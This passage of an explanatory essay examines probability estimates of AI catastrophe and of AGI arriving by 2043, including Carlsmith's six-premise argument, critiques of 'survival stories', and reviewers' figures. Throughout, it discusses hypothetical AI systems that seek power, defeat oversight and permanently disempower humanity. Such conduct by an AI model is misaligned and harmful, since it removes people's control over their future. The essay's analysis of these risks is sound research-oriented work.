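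They prefer this framing because it shifts the burden of proof. A skeptic can dismiss any detailed story of destruction as speculative, but a skeptic who is asked how humanity will survive has to offer a story too, which may be just as speculative. The paper gives several sets of probabilities that the survival stories come true.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
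|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a probability between 0.05 and 0.25. They report a range of 24 to 81 percent for the probability of destruction, but the lower figure should be 32 percent, which is 0.75^4. They also say that the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of the two probabilities of destruction. The two probabilities of survival are 99.99 and 34 percent, which differ by a factor of about three.

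Cappelen and colleagues conclude from these figures that anyone who isn't unreasonably optimistic should put the risk at about 5 percent or more. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80 percent chance that at least one of the two plateaus happens. To keep the risk below 5 percent, they must give more than a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight succeeds if neither plateau happens. Two stories at 50 percent each already reach 75 percent, so this takes only slightly better than even odds on each. Someone who gives each of the four stories a 53 percent chance puts the risk just under 5 percent. The arithmetic therefore does little to establish the conclusion, which depends on the paper's reasons for giving some of the stories less than even odds.

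Those reasons include competition between AI developers, which makes a worldwide ban hard to agree on and maintain, and conflicts over resources between people and AI. The paper's case against oversight depends partly on the long period it considers, a few thousand years. Small risks add up over that time unless they are perfectly correlated. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years, humanity would have a 5 percent chance of lasting 3,000 years. A reader interested only in this century could reasonably give oversight a much higher probability of working. The paper also counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not the loss of political control alone.

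Safeguards can also share a flaw, as in the earlier example of the ten misleading research papers. Cappelen and colleagues rightly address this by asking for conditional probabilities, but readers still have to imagine what the world would be like if three survival stories had already failed.

### Grossi's corrections

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that 6.25 percent is too low even for someone with no opinion about any of the four stories. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. The first kind is useless if alignment has failed, so he cuts oversight's chance of success from 50 to 25 percent. The probability of destruction becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4 percent. He then adds a third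 kind of oversight, which works by banning powerful AI and so is useless if the cultural plateau has failed. This reduces oversight's chance of success to one in six and raises the probability of destruction to 10.4 percent.

The multiplications are correct, although Grossi describes the rise from 6.25 to 9.4 percent as roughly a third when it is a half. But the original 50 percent for oversight already assumed that alignment had failed, so halving it for that reason counts the failure twice, which was also the mistake in the fusion example.

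Grossi's assumptions also conflict with each other. He gives alignment a 50 percent chance and says that if AI is aligned, the first kind of oversight is certain to work. That kind of oversight must then have at least a 50 percent chance of working, but his calculation is correct only if that chance is 25 percent. If oversight of every kind has a 50 percent chance in total, as he assumes, the futures with aligned AI account for all of it. Oversight then never works when alignment fails, and the probability of destruction is 12.5 percent.

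His point is still a useful warning for anyone estimating the probabilities. A reader who gave oversight a probability of 0.5 while picturing helpful AI assistants monitoring dangerous ones was not really assuming that alignment had failed, and should lower the estimate.

Another objection is that failed attempts can do damage. Grossi suggests that money for nuclear research dried up after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, leaving the world with older and less safe reactors. A ban on AI research might do similar damage if it held for a while and then collapsed, because the people in charge of oversight would have fallen behind. The multiplication can account for this, but the reader has to remember to average the probability for oversight, given that the cultural plateau has failed, over both futures where nobody tried a ban and futures where a ban broke down.

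Grossi's most serious objection is that the list may be incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that readers could add a fifth item for all other survival stories, but nobody knows what probability to give it. At 50 percent, it would halve the risk from 6.25 to 3.1 percent. Grossi adds that if the fifth item turned out to consist of four equally possible stories, giving each 50 percent would lower the risk to 0.39 percent. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for any number, or even a range.

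The step from 3.1 to 0.39 percent repeats the error of splitting a premise and giving each part the whole premise's probability. If the unlisted stories together have a 50 percent chance of saving humanity, four of them must each have about a 16 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have failed. The claim that no range is possible is also wrong. Adding the unlisted stories can only lower the risk, so with even odds on each of the four listed stories, the risk is between zero and 6.25 percent.

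### Bounds from both sides

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, another commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung uses this to estimate the risk. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, because humanity might survive in a way that nobody listed. A chain of premises leading to catastrophe gives a lower bound, because the catastrophe might happen in some other way. Dung proposes making both estimates and looking for the answer between them. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate is wrong.

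Suppose a reader accepts the 7.7 percent from the seven-premise example and also gives each of the four survival stories even odds. If a permanent loss of control counts as destruction, these probabilities imply that the risk is at least 7.7 percent and at most 6.25 percent. The bounds conflict despite their different time spans, because a catastrophe before 2100 is also a catastrophe within a few thousand years. The reader has to change at least one of the eleven probabilities. Someone who agrees with the alignment fan instead can consistently put the risk between 7.7 and 21.6 percent.

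The accuracy of the bounds depends on the probabilities used to calculate them. A reader who is too pessimistic about alignment may get an upper bound that is too high, which only widens the range, but for one who is too optimistic, the true risk may lie above the upper bound. A careful reader would therefore use low probabilities of survival for the upper bound and low probabilities of catastrophe for the lower bound.

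Dung's example of a neglected survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems. Some or all of them might have aims that conflict with people's, but none could take over because the others would stop it. Dung compares this to the present, in which no single person can destroy humanity and large groups find it hard to coordinate. *AI Survival Stories* mentions this possibility and classes it as a special case of oversight. Dung replies that the label makes no difference if nobody was thinking of such worlds when they estimated the chance that oversight would work. Adding an "everything else" category does not help much either, because people cannot judge the probability of scenarios they haven't imagined.

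In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen and colleagues agree "in principle" that their method gives an upper bound. They are happy to add many competing AI systems as a fifth story, but are unsure how much it would help. In a simple model where the AI systems bargain, people's share of the world's resources roughly matches the share of systems that are aligned. But the systems might fight instead, and the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity even while aligned ones exist.

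They doubt that the missing stories make much difference. Suppose someone estimates the chance that a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimating the probability of each. The result is strictly an upper bound, since something else could come up, but in practice the list covers nearly everything. The comparison favors their method, because people have been to many parties and know why friends miss them, while nobody has seen a world with extremely powerful AI. The first round of commentaries already led them to accept a fifth story, which is at least some evidence that their list of stories is incomplete.

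### Many routes to ruin

People who expect a catastrophe often stress that the probability of a single chain is only a lower bound on the total risk. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has argued that there are many routes to ruin, while a good outcome requires many things to go right. On this view, showing that one detailed scenario is improbable does little to lower the estimate of total risk. Similarly, Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that there is one way to specify an AI's goals correctly and many ways to get them wrong.

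The number of routes to a conclusion doesn't determine how likely they are. There are 9,999,999 ways to misdial a seven-digit telephone number, but people usually dial correctly. Soares's claim depends on the routes having substantial probabilities, which people may overestimate, the opposite of the error that Yudkowsky found in long chains.

Suppose someone lists ten routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones haven't. The chance of escaping all ten is 0.9^10, or 35 percent, so the estimated risk is 65 percent. If the right figure for each route is 2 percent, the risk is 18 percent. Ten percent may sound modest for one route, just as 80 percent can sound generous for one premise in a chain. But a person who keeps adding routes, and never gives one less than 10 percent, can push the total as close to certainty as they like.

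Adding the probabilities of different routes to catastrophe can count the same futures more than once. "An AI causes a pandemic" and "terrorists use AI to cause a pandemic" overlap, for example, since the terrorists might be working with an AI that has plans of its own. If each of ten routes had a probability of 15 percent, adding them would give 150 percent. Dung avoids this by estimating the probability of each new route assuming that the earlier ones did not occur.

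Routes may also share a premise. If every route needs AI to become extremely powerful, and that has a probability of 0.6, the total risk cannot exceed 60 percent however many routes there are. If ten independent routes each have a 10 percent chance once such AI exists, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65 percent, and the total risk is 0.6 × 65 percent, or 39 percent.

Growiec and Prettner give a formula with two routes that share their first two steps. They use the term transformative AI for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The probability that it arrives is p₁, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the main decisions in society. On the first route to catastrophe, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, with probability p₃. On the second, its goals are right at first, but it cannot correct them when they later turn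 out to be wrong or drift, with probability p₄. The total is:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The factor (1 − p₃) prevents double counting, because the second route applies only if the AI's goals were right at the start. With all four probabilities at 0.5, the first route contributes 12.5 percent and the second 6.25 percent, for a total of about 19 percent. Ignoring the second route would therefore miss a third of the risk. The second route accounts for a larger share of the risk when early misalignment is less likely. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, with p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.3, p₃ = 0.3 and p₄ = 0.5, it contributes more than half of a total of about 20 percent.

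The formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, so Growiec and Prettner say the total risk should be higher. But they also assume that an AI unable to correct its goals will certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. If its original goals might never need correcting, the second term is too large. Their 19 percent is therefore not strictly a lower bound, even for a reader who accepts 0.5 for every input.

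## What did a ten-step estimate of AI progress find, and how has it fared?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made their ten-step estimate in 2023 for an Open Philanthropy contest that asked how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by January 1, 2043. The judges had given probabilities from about 10 to 45 percent, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders arrived at 0.4 percent. Neither was dismissive of AI. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had written his doctorate on possible successors to the transistor.

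The contest set a high bar for AGI, which had to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, after quick and affordable training. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such AI had to be in wide use by the deadline, and they set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including training and any robot body. That limit is generous, since about 90 percent of the world's workers earned less. But an AI as intelligent as any person, which advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers, would not count if it cost too much to run.

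The table gives their probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps succeed. The third column shows the final result if that step were certain and the other nine probabilities stayed the same.

| | Step | By 2043 | Result if certain | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 0.7% | 85% |
| 2 | AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | 1.0% | not needed |
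| 3 | Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% | 75% |
| 4 | Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 0.7% | 90% |
| 5 | Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 0.9% | 99% |
| 6 | Regulation does not cause too long a delay | 70% | 0.6% | 90% |
| 7 | AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% | 0.4% | 95% |
| 8 | War does not | 70% | 0.6% | 90% |
| 9 | Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% | 95% |
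| 10 | Economic depression does not | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |
| | **Product** | **0.4%** | | **41%** |

### The three lowest numbers

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started their 16 percent estimate for running costs from the human brain, which they think does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 arithmetic operations per second. That is at least a thousand times the top of the range Carlsmith got by counting signals between nerve cells. One reason for their higher figure was an experiment that had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single nerve cell. They also argued that a cell computes each time it could fire, perhaps 100 times a second, and not only when it does, about once a second.

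Renting enough chips to do that much arithmetic would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour in 2023, so costs had to fall roughly 100,000-fold. They expected chips to become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective. The rest of the reduction had to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain. Since nobody knew how much AGI would need, they gave equal probability to ten cases, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation to many thousands of times as much. They then combined these cases with five possible rates of progress in chips and added up the probabilities of the combinations that cost less than $25 an hour.

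Several combinations come to exactly $25 an hour, and the 16 percent figure appears to exclude them. Counting them as successes would raise the step's probability to about 25 percent and the final result to 0.6 percent.

They gave step 2 a 40 percent chance because people learn most skills by trial and error. An AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another, improving each time, any faster than a human chef can. If AGI needed 20 or 30 years of such practice, it would miss the deadline even if somebody invented it tomorrow. To avoid this delay, developers would need realistic simulations, huge sets of recordings of people at work, or many copies of an AI that practice at once and pool what they learn.

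The 46 percent for chips and power assumes that AI has to do about a tenth of the world's work, or a trillion hours a year. It is the average chance of meeting demand across seven levels, which the estimate treats as equally likely. The lowest level needs fewer than 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) and less than one large power plant, and the estimate gives a 98 percent chance of meeting it. The highest needs more than a billion wafers and 10,000 plants, and the estimate gives that a chance of under 1 percent.

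### How much each part matters

The cost of running AI has by far the largest effect on the result, but making that step certain raises the result to only 2.5 percent. The four steps about regulation, war, pandemics and depression multiply to 42 percent, so they reduce the result from 0.95 to 0.4 percent. Someone who thinks that nothing will interrupt AI development would also remove step 7, and the remaining technical steps give 1.1 percent.

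Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought even 3 percent was unlikely because it was so hard to reach by changing a few numbers. Treating steps 1 and 2 as certain and removing all five possible delays gives 4.4 percent. Treating robots and chip production as certain and raising the cost step to 80 percent gives 7.2 percent. Their most extreme example doubles all five technical probabilities, capping them at 100 percent, and removes steps 6 and 7. They describe the result as barely above 10 percent, but it is 14 percent.

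They also thought their estimates were generous. They said that giving a roughly 20 percent chance that AGI would need a thousandth of a brain's computation or less might be "irresponsibly" optimistic. They doubted that early AI would speed up the remaining steps much, because earlier technologies had not done so. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, and computers helped design better computers, yet both took decades to change the economy. Investors did not seem to expect AGI soon either. Long-term interest rates were low, and the AI company Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of only about $4 billion.

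They use the 2100 column to answer the complaint that multiplying ten factors always gives a tiny product. The same list gives 41 percent by 2100, so it can produce a high number, but this doesn't show that the numbers for 2043 are right.

### The objections

Readers who discussed the paper online first objected to its list of steps. They argued that an expensive AGI without robots might still be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Removing steps 3 and 4 raises the estimate from 0.4 percent to 4 percent, and removing step 5 as well raises it to 9 percent. Others pointed out that an AI that needs something moved can pay a person to move it. Sanders replied that the contest had asked about AI that can do nearly all human work, and that hiring someone to do a job is not the same as doing it. He is right about the contest question, so the 0.4 percent is not an estimate of the chance of dangerous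 AI.

A deeper objection was that success at one step can make up for failure at another. If five independent quantities each vary symmetrically around their average, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their total is above average is one half. AI progress may be more like the total. Better algorithms can make up for scarce chips, and cleverer AI can get by with clumsier robots. Sanders answered that the probabilities were conditional. That doesn't meet the objection, because multiplying conditional probabilities gives the chance that every step succeeds, and the critic's point was that not every step has to. The paper does allow for such trade-offs within step 3, where very efficient AI can make up for slow progress in chips.

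Sanders thought the biggest disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development. Critics expected AI to automate research long before it could do every job, which would make cheaper chips, better robots and faster learning all more likely. He expected a smaller speedup. If AI did half the work of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees, he said, they could do the work of 800, which would help but would not transform the field. Researchers would still have to wait for computing time to run their experiments.

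The last five steps also include only events that slow AI down. One critic added three that could speed it up: an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive AGI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5 percent chance of putting AGI back on schedule raises the result from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent, and giving each a 1 percent chance raises it to about 3 percent. The critic conceded that delaying AGI is easier than putting it back on schedule if most futures miss the deadline by decades. Sanders called it "very reasonable" to include such events.

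Other objections concerned the conditional probabilities. Much of the risk in the war step comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But if step 5 has succeeded, companies have built a great many new chip factories, probably in several countries, so losing Taiwan would matter less. Sanders agreed that their number might be too pessimistic because they had been thinking of where factories are today.

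There is a similar problem between steps 3 and 5. Three of the seven levels of demand in step 5 require 100 million wafers or more. At the prices the paper assumes for future chips, 100 million wafers would cost about $110 for every hour of AI work. If step 3's $25 limit includes training, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say it does, then assuming step 3 has succeeded should rule out those three levels. The average over the other four is 79 percent, compared with 46 percent over all seven, and the final result rises to 0.7 percent.

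### Another entry, another method

Another entry to the contest put the probability of AGI by 2043 at about 14 percent, with a range from 7 to 21. Its author adjusted four published forecasts to the 2043 deadline, which gave 21.9, 58.3, 13.5 and 8.2 percent. The first, from Carlsmith's work, got a weight of 0.4 and the others got 0.2 each, for a weighted average of 24.8 percent. The author then lowered this to account for factors such as recessions and the availability of cheap human labor, while allowing for new kinds of AI that might bring AGI sooner.

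This method avoids a long chain but has its own weaknesses. The adjustment assumes that probability builds up evenly over the years, so a forecast of 50 percent by 2040 becomes 58.3 percent by 2043. The weights are subjective, and any mistake that all four forecasters share carries over into the average. The entry's definition of AGI was also easier to satisfy. For instance, a lasting rise in world economic growth to about 6 percent a year would have been enough, whether or not AI could do nearly every job. The gap between 14 and 0.4 percent therefore reflects different definitions as well as different methods.

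### Learning and running costs since 2023

Steps 1 and 2 look more likely than they did in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not expect the approach behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to lead to AGI without new breakthroughs. Developers have since trained language models by having them attempt huge numbers of math and programming problems, with computers checking the answers. Many copies can practice at once, which is one of the shortcuts Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said step 2 would need. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and AI has since gone far beyond that level.

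The shortcut works best where a computer can check an answer quickly. Sanders gave a swimming instructor as a harder case, because an instructor can't learn the job by making thousands of mistakes with children. A company's chief executive may wait years to find out whether a decision was good. Progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about jobs like these, though an AI might learn them partly from what it already knows.

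Step 3 has probably changed the most. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of GPT-4's output. In August 2025 it charged $10 for a million from GPT-5, a much better model. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so $25 buys nearly 1.9 million words, which would take a fast typist almost 400 hours to type. AI that reasons at length or works in large teams uses far more tokens, so difficult work can still cost more than $25 an hour. But AI is already much cheaper than a person for many of the office tasks it can do.

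Self-driving cars test the brain comparison behind the 16 percent. In the online discussion, a critic estimated that existing cars used about 10^14 operations per second, and argued that the paper's method implied they needed vastly more. Sanders called this an "excellent argument". He replied that if driving takes 1 percent of a brain, the method would have given a range from 10^14 to 10^23, which put the cars at the lower end. He added that they still drove worse than people in unusual situations. By the end of 2025, Waymo was selling rides without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Sanders had also said that lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would raise the probability of step 3 by 10 to 20 percentage points.

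Waymo's success is less surprising given his overall forecast. He had said that driverless taxis across the United States by 2030 would fit his expectations if they remained rare elsewhere. Rapid expansion to every country would have made him much more optimistic about AGI.

### Robots, chips and power

The price of robots is no longer the main obstacle in step 4. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that a robot lasting 20,000 working hours could cost up to $200,000 and still satisfy the step. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a humanoid household robot at $20,000. However, 1X planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not learned, and nobody yet knows how long such machines will last. The paper also assumed that about 40 million robots a year would be needed, but manufacturers shipped only roughly ten thousand humanoids in 2025. The step looks somewhat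 more likely than before, mainly because better AI should let the same hardware do more.

Chip production has grown faster than they expected. In early 2023, Nvidia was selling about $16 billion of data-center equipment a year, and they considered 50 percent annual growth until 2042 an aggressive assumption. That rate would have brought sales to $36 billion after two years. Nvidia reported $115 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, about two years later and a sevenfold rise. Some of the increase came from higher prices, so the number of wafers rose less.

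Money has also been easier to find than they expected. They wrote that a single company might find it "wildly difficult" to raise $100 billion or $1 trillion for AGI. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. That September, OpenAI and Nvidia announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of computing equipment, which would use about as much power as ten large nuclear reactors produce. These were only plans, and connecting a large site to the grid can take years. But step 5 now looks more likely than the 46 percent they gave it, especially since efficient AI would need fewer chips.

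Investors have also changed their minds. In September 2025 they valued Anthropic at $183 billion, about 45 times the figure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had cited as evidence that informed people did not expect AGI soon.

### Delays, and AI that does AI research

Regulation is harder to judge. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025, but it does not stop companies from building more capable ones. In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025. So far, regulation has not caused the kind of delay that step 6 is about. But the paper predicted that governments would react more strongly as AI came closer to replacing people, and that prediction has not yet been tested. More capable AI makes a strict law or an agreed pause more likely, so progress that raises the probability of the first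 five steps may lower the probability of steps 6 and 7.

The paper's estimates for war, pandemics and depression multiply to a 60 percent chance that none of them derails AI progress in the roughly 20 years from publication to the deadline. If the risk is the same every year, that chance rises to about 66 percent for the 16 years that remain. Chip production has begun to spread, and a factory in Arizona made its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but the world still depends heavily on Taiwan.

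The biggest change concerns what Sanders saw as the main disagreement. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves computer programs by proposing changes and testing them. It had found a way to recover 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity, shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent and simplified a circuit in a future AI chip. The gains are small, but they affect three of the paper's steps, and AI's share of the work at the leading laboratories has grown a great deal since then. Sanders may still be right that computing time limits the speed of research, but the paper's assumption that AI would help with the other steps only late in the period now looks doubtful.

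The effect on the total depends on the probabilities a reader assigns. Suppose someone now gives the first five steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which multiply to 24 percent. Multiplying that by the paper's original probabilities of avoiding each of the five delays gives 9 percent, more than 20 times the original estimate. The result would be higher for someone who expects AGI within ten years, because a war or depression in 2040 could not delay AGI that already existed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised such readers to reduce the chances of a delay substantially.

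Sanders also made a quick guess of 3 percent for 2053, because ten more years would leave time to build factories and recover from setbacks. Evidence since then suggests the technical steps are moving faster than he and Allyn-Feuer expected. But the contest question remains open, because AI still can't do nearly all human work for $25 an hour and the deadline is 16 years away.

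## What have such estimates said about the risk of AI catastrophe?

Much of the later work on multiplying the probabilities of premises about AI catastrophe starts from the six-premise argument that Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. The argument concerns AI that is better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands what it could gain from power over people. Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise is to come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones do.

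| | Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | A version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than one that will, but looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
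| 5 | This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. People could survive such an event, so the 5 percent estimate covers more than extinction.

Premises 3 and 5 have the lowest probabilities. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build AI that would never seek power, but developers only have to prevent power-seeking in the situations a system will encounter. He also expects tests to expose many dangerous systems before anyone uses them. Premise 5 requires the harm to go far beyond $1 trillion, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, until humanity loses control of its future. He still gives it 40 percent, because a world in which AI had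 done $1 trillion of damage would already have failed to act on earlier warnings.

### How Carlsmith checked the number

Carlsmith accepts that all three of Yudkowsky's criticisms of the method could apply to his argument. To partly guard against poor conditioning and middling probabilities, he rewrote the argument with only three premises: such AI becomes possible (65 percent), safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35 percent), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20 percent). The product is 4.6 percent. He also restated the premises in terms of things going well, which gave about a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. This agreement is weak evidence, because he already knew his six original numbers and was trying to keep his answers consistent. He doubts that the exercise removed much bias.

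He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build such AI out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous system by accident.

He was unsure of the total. When he chose high values for every premise, the product was about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also had two general reasons to distrust the argument. Detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and the people he talked to most about AI risk were unusually worried about it.

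One critic thought 5 percent was far too low, since it means being 95 percent sure that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. Carlsmith answered that it isn't strange to be confident that one particular cause won't kill or disempower everyone, and that people have to look at the evidence for each premise.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising just the probabilities of premises 3 and 5 from 40 to 57 percent each would be enough to produce this change. In November 2025, as he left Open Philanthropy to help the AI company Anthropic design the character of its Claude models, Carlsmith wrote that he was "substantially more worried" about existential risk from misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic.

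### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy invited people to review the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve reviews are public. Four are by philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Six are by people who work on AI or forecast its effects: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares. The other two reviewers, a software engineer and a computer scientist, are anonymous. Later, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a panel of superforecasters about the same premises. They answered individually, then discussed the questions as a team and updated their answers in May 2023.

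| | 1 Possible | 2 Incentives | 3 Hard to make safe | 4 Great damage | 5 Loss of power | 6 Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
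| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

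The table leaves out two reviewers. Soares used only three premises, which he put at 85, 95 and 95 percent, for an overall probability of 77 percent or more. The computer scientist did not answer every question, but put the overall probability below 0.001 percent. The twelve reviewers' overall estimates average about 17 percent, with a median just under 3 percent. The average is much higher than the median because of the high estimates from Soares and Kokotajlo.

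Thorstad's result, about one in five million, is so low almost entirely because of the probabilities he gives premises 3 and 5. With Carlsmith's 40 percent for each, his product would be 0.7 percent. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI would tend to seek power at all, and he later examined the mathematical results cited for this claim. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. If he is right, there is one less reason to believe premise 3. But that isn't evidence that AI won't seek power, so it can't by itself support a probability as low as 0.1 percent.

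Most of the other gaps have no single cause. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44 percent and Garfinkel's to 0.4 percent, a ratio of more than 100, but their largest differences on individual premises are fivefold on premise 3, threefold on premise 5 and 2.5-fold on premise 1. If they agreed on any one of these premises, their final estimates would still differ at least twentyfold.

The superforecasters are more inclined than Carlsmith to expect powerful AI that is hard to make safe. Their first three probabilities multiply to 42 percent, twice his 21 percent. But their last three multiply to 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent, and their probability for premise 5 is an eighth of his. They think people would probably stop the AI before it did $1 trillion of damage, and almost certainly before it took control.

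The superforecasters' 40 percent for premise 6 may reflect different values. Someone who expects AI to run the world well could accept that nearly everyone had lost power and deny that this was a catastrophe. Carlsmith considered this question largely a matter of ethics, where a good forecasting record helps little. He moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' total because their written arguments had not persuaded him and nobody knows how accurate they are over such long periods.

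Some overall answers also differ from the products. Kokotajlo, who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, gave 65 percent overall, although his numbers multiply to 44 percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of their median overall answer. People who distrust their own chain may give a different total when asked directly, but using medians can also produce a gap even when each person's total matches their own product. Suppose three people give two premises probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.2 and 0.2. The median for each premise is 0.2, so the medians multiply to 0.04, but the median of the three people's products is 0.18.

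The reviewers may also have stayed close to Carlsmith's numbers because they had just read them. Four of them gave premise 2 exactly his 80 percent, and Aschenbrenner repeated his figures for premises 2, 3 and 4. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's estimate is a better check because he assigned probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 percent overall, and later thought 4 percent was more accurate because he had given premise 4 too low a probability.

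### Lifland's objection to the framing

Lifland used Carlsmith's premises but thinks they lead readers toward low estimates. He would instead ask how likely humanity is to reach a stable state in which nobody deploys an AI that takes over the world. This is like the "win conditions" that players often think about in strategy board games, which are positions from which they can be fairly sure of winning.

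The two questions should lead to the same answer, but Carlsmith's premises make readers more likely to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would succeed. Safety requires that no developer release a system that takes over. If 20 developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of releasing one, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one did. A reader who had pictured a single developer would think 88 percent far too high.

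Carlsmith replied that asking about a good future would bring in many dangers outside his topic, such as people misusing AI that does what they tell it. Lifland agreed, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent this particular catastrophe. His own answers show that a careful reader can account for many developers within the six premises. He kept Carlsmith's 65 percent for premise 1 and still reached an overall estimate of 30 percent, or 35 to 40 percent including other kinds of AI catastrophe.

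### Five chances to escape

Risk estimates that start from survival can be low. In his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Bentham's Bulldog lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe and calculates a low risk from them.

| | Way to escape | Probability, if the earlier ones fail | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
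| 3 | Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| 4 | After a near miss, people shut dangerous AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| 5 | The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The 2.6 percent covers only AI whose aims conflict with people's. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a further risk of about 8 percent that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way, such as through misuse. He treats even a 2.6 percent risk as serious, comparing it to being driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven before.

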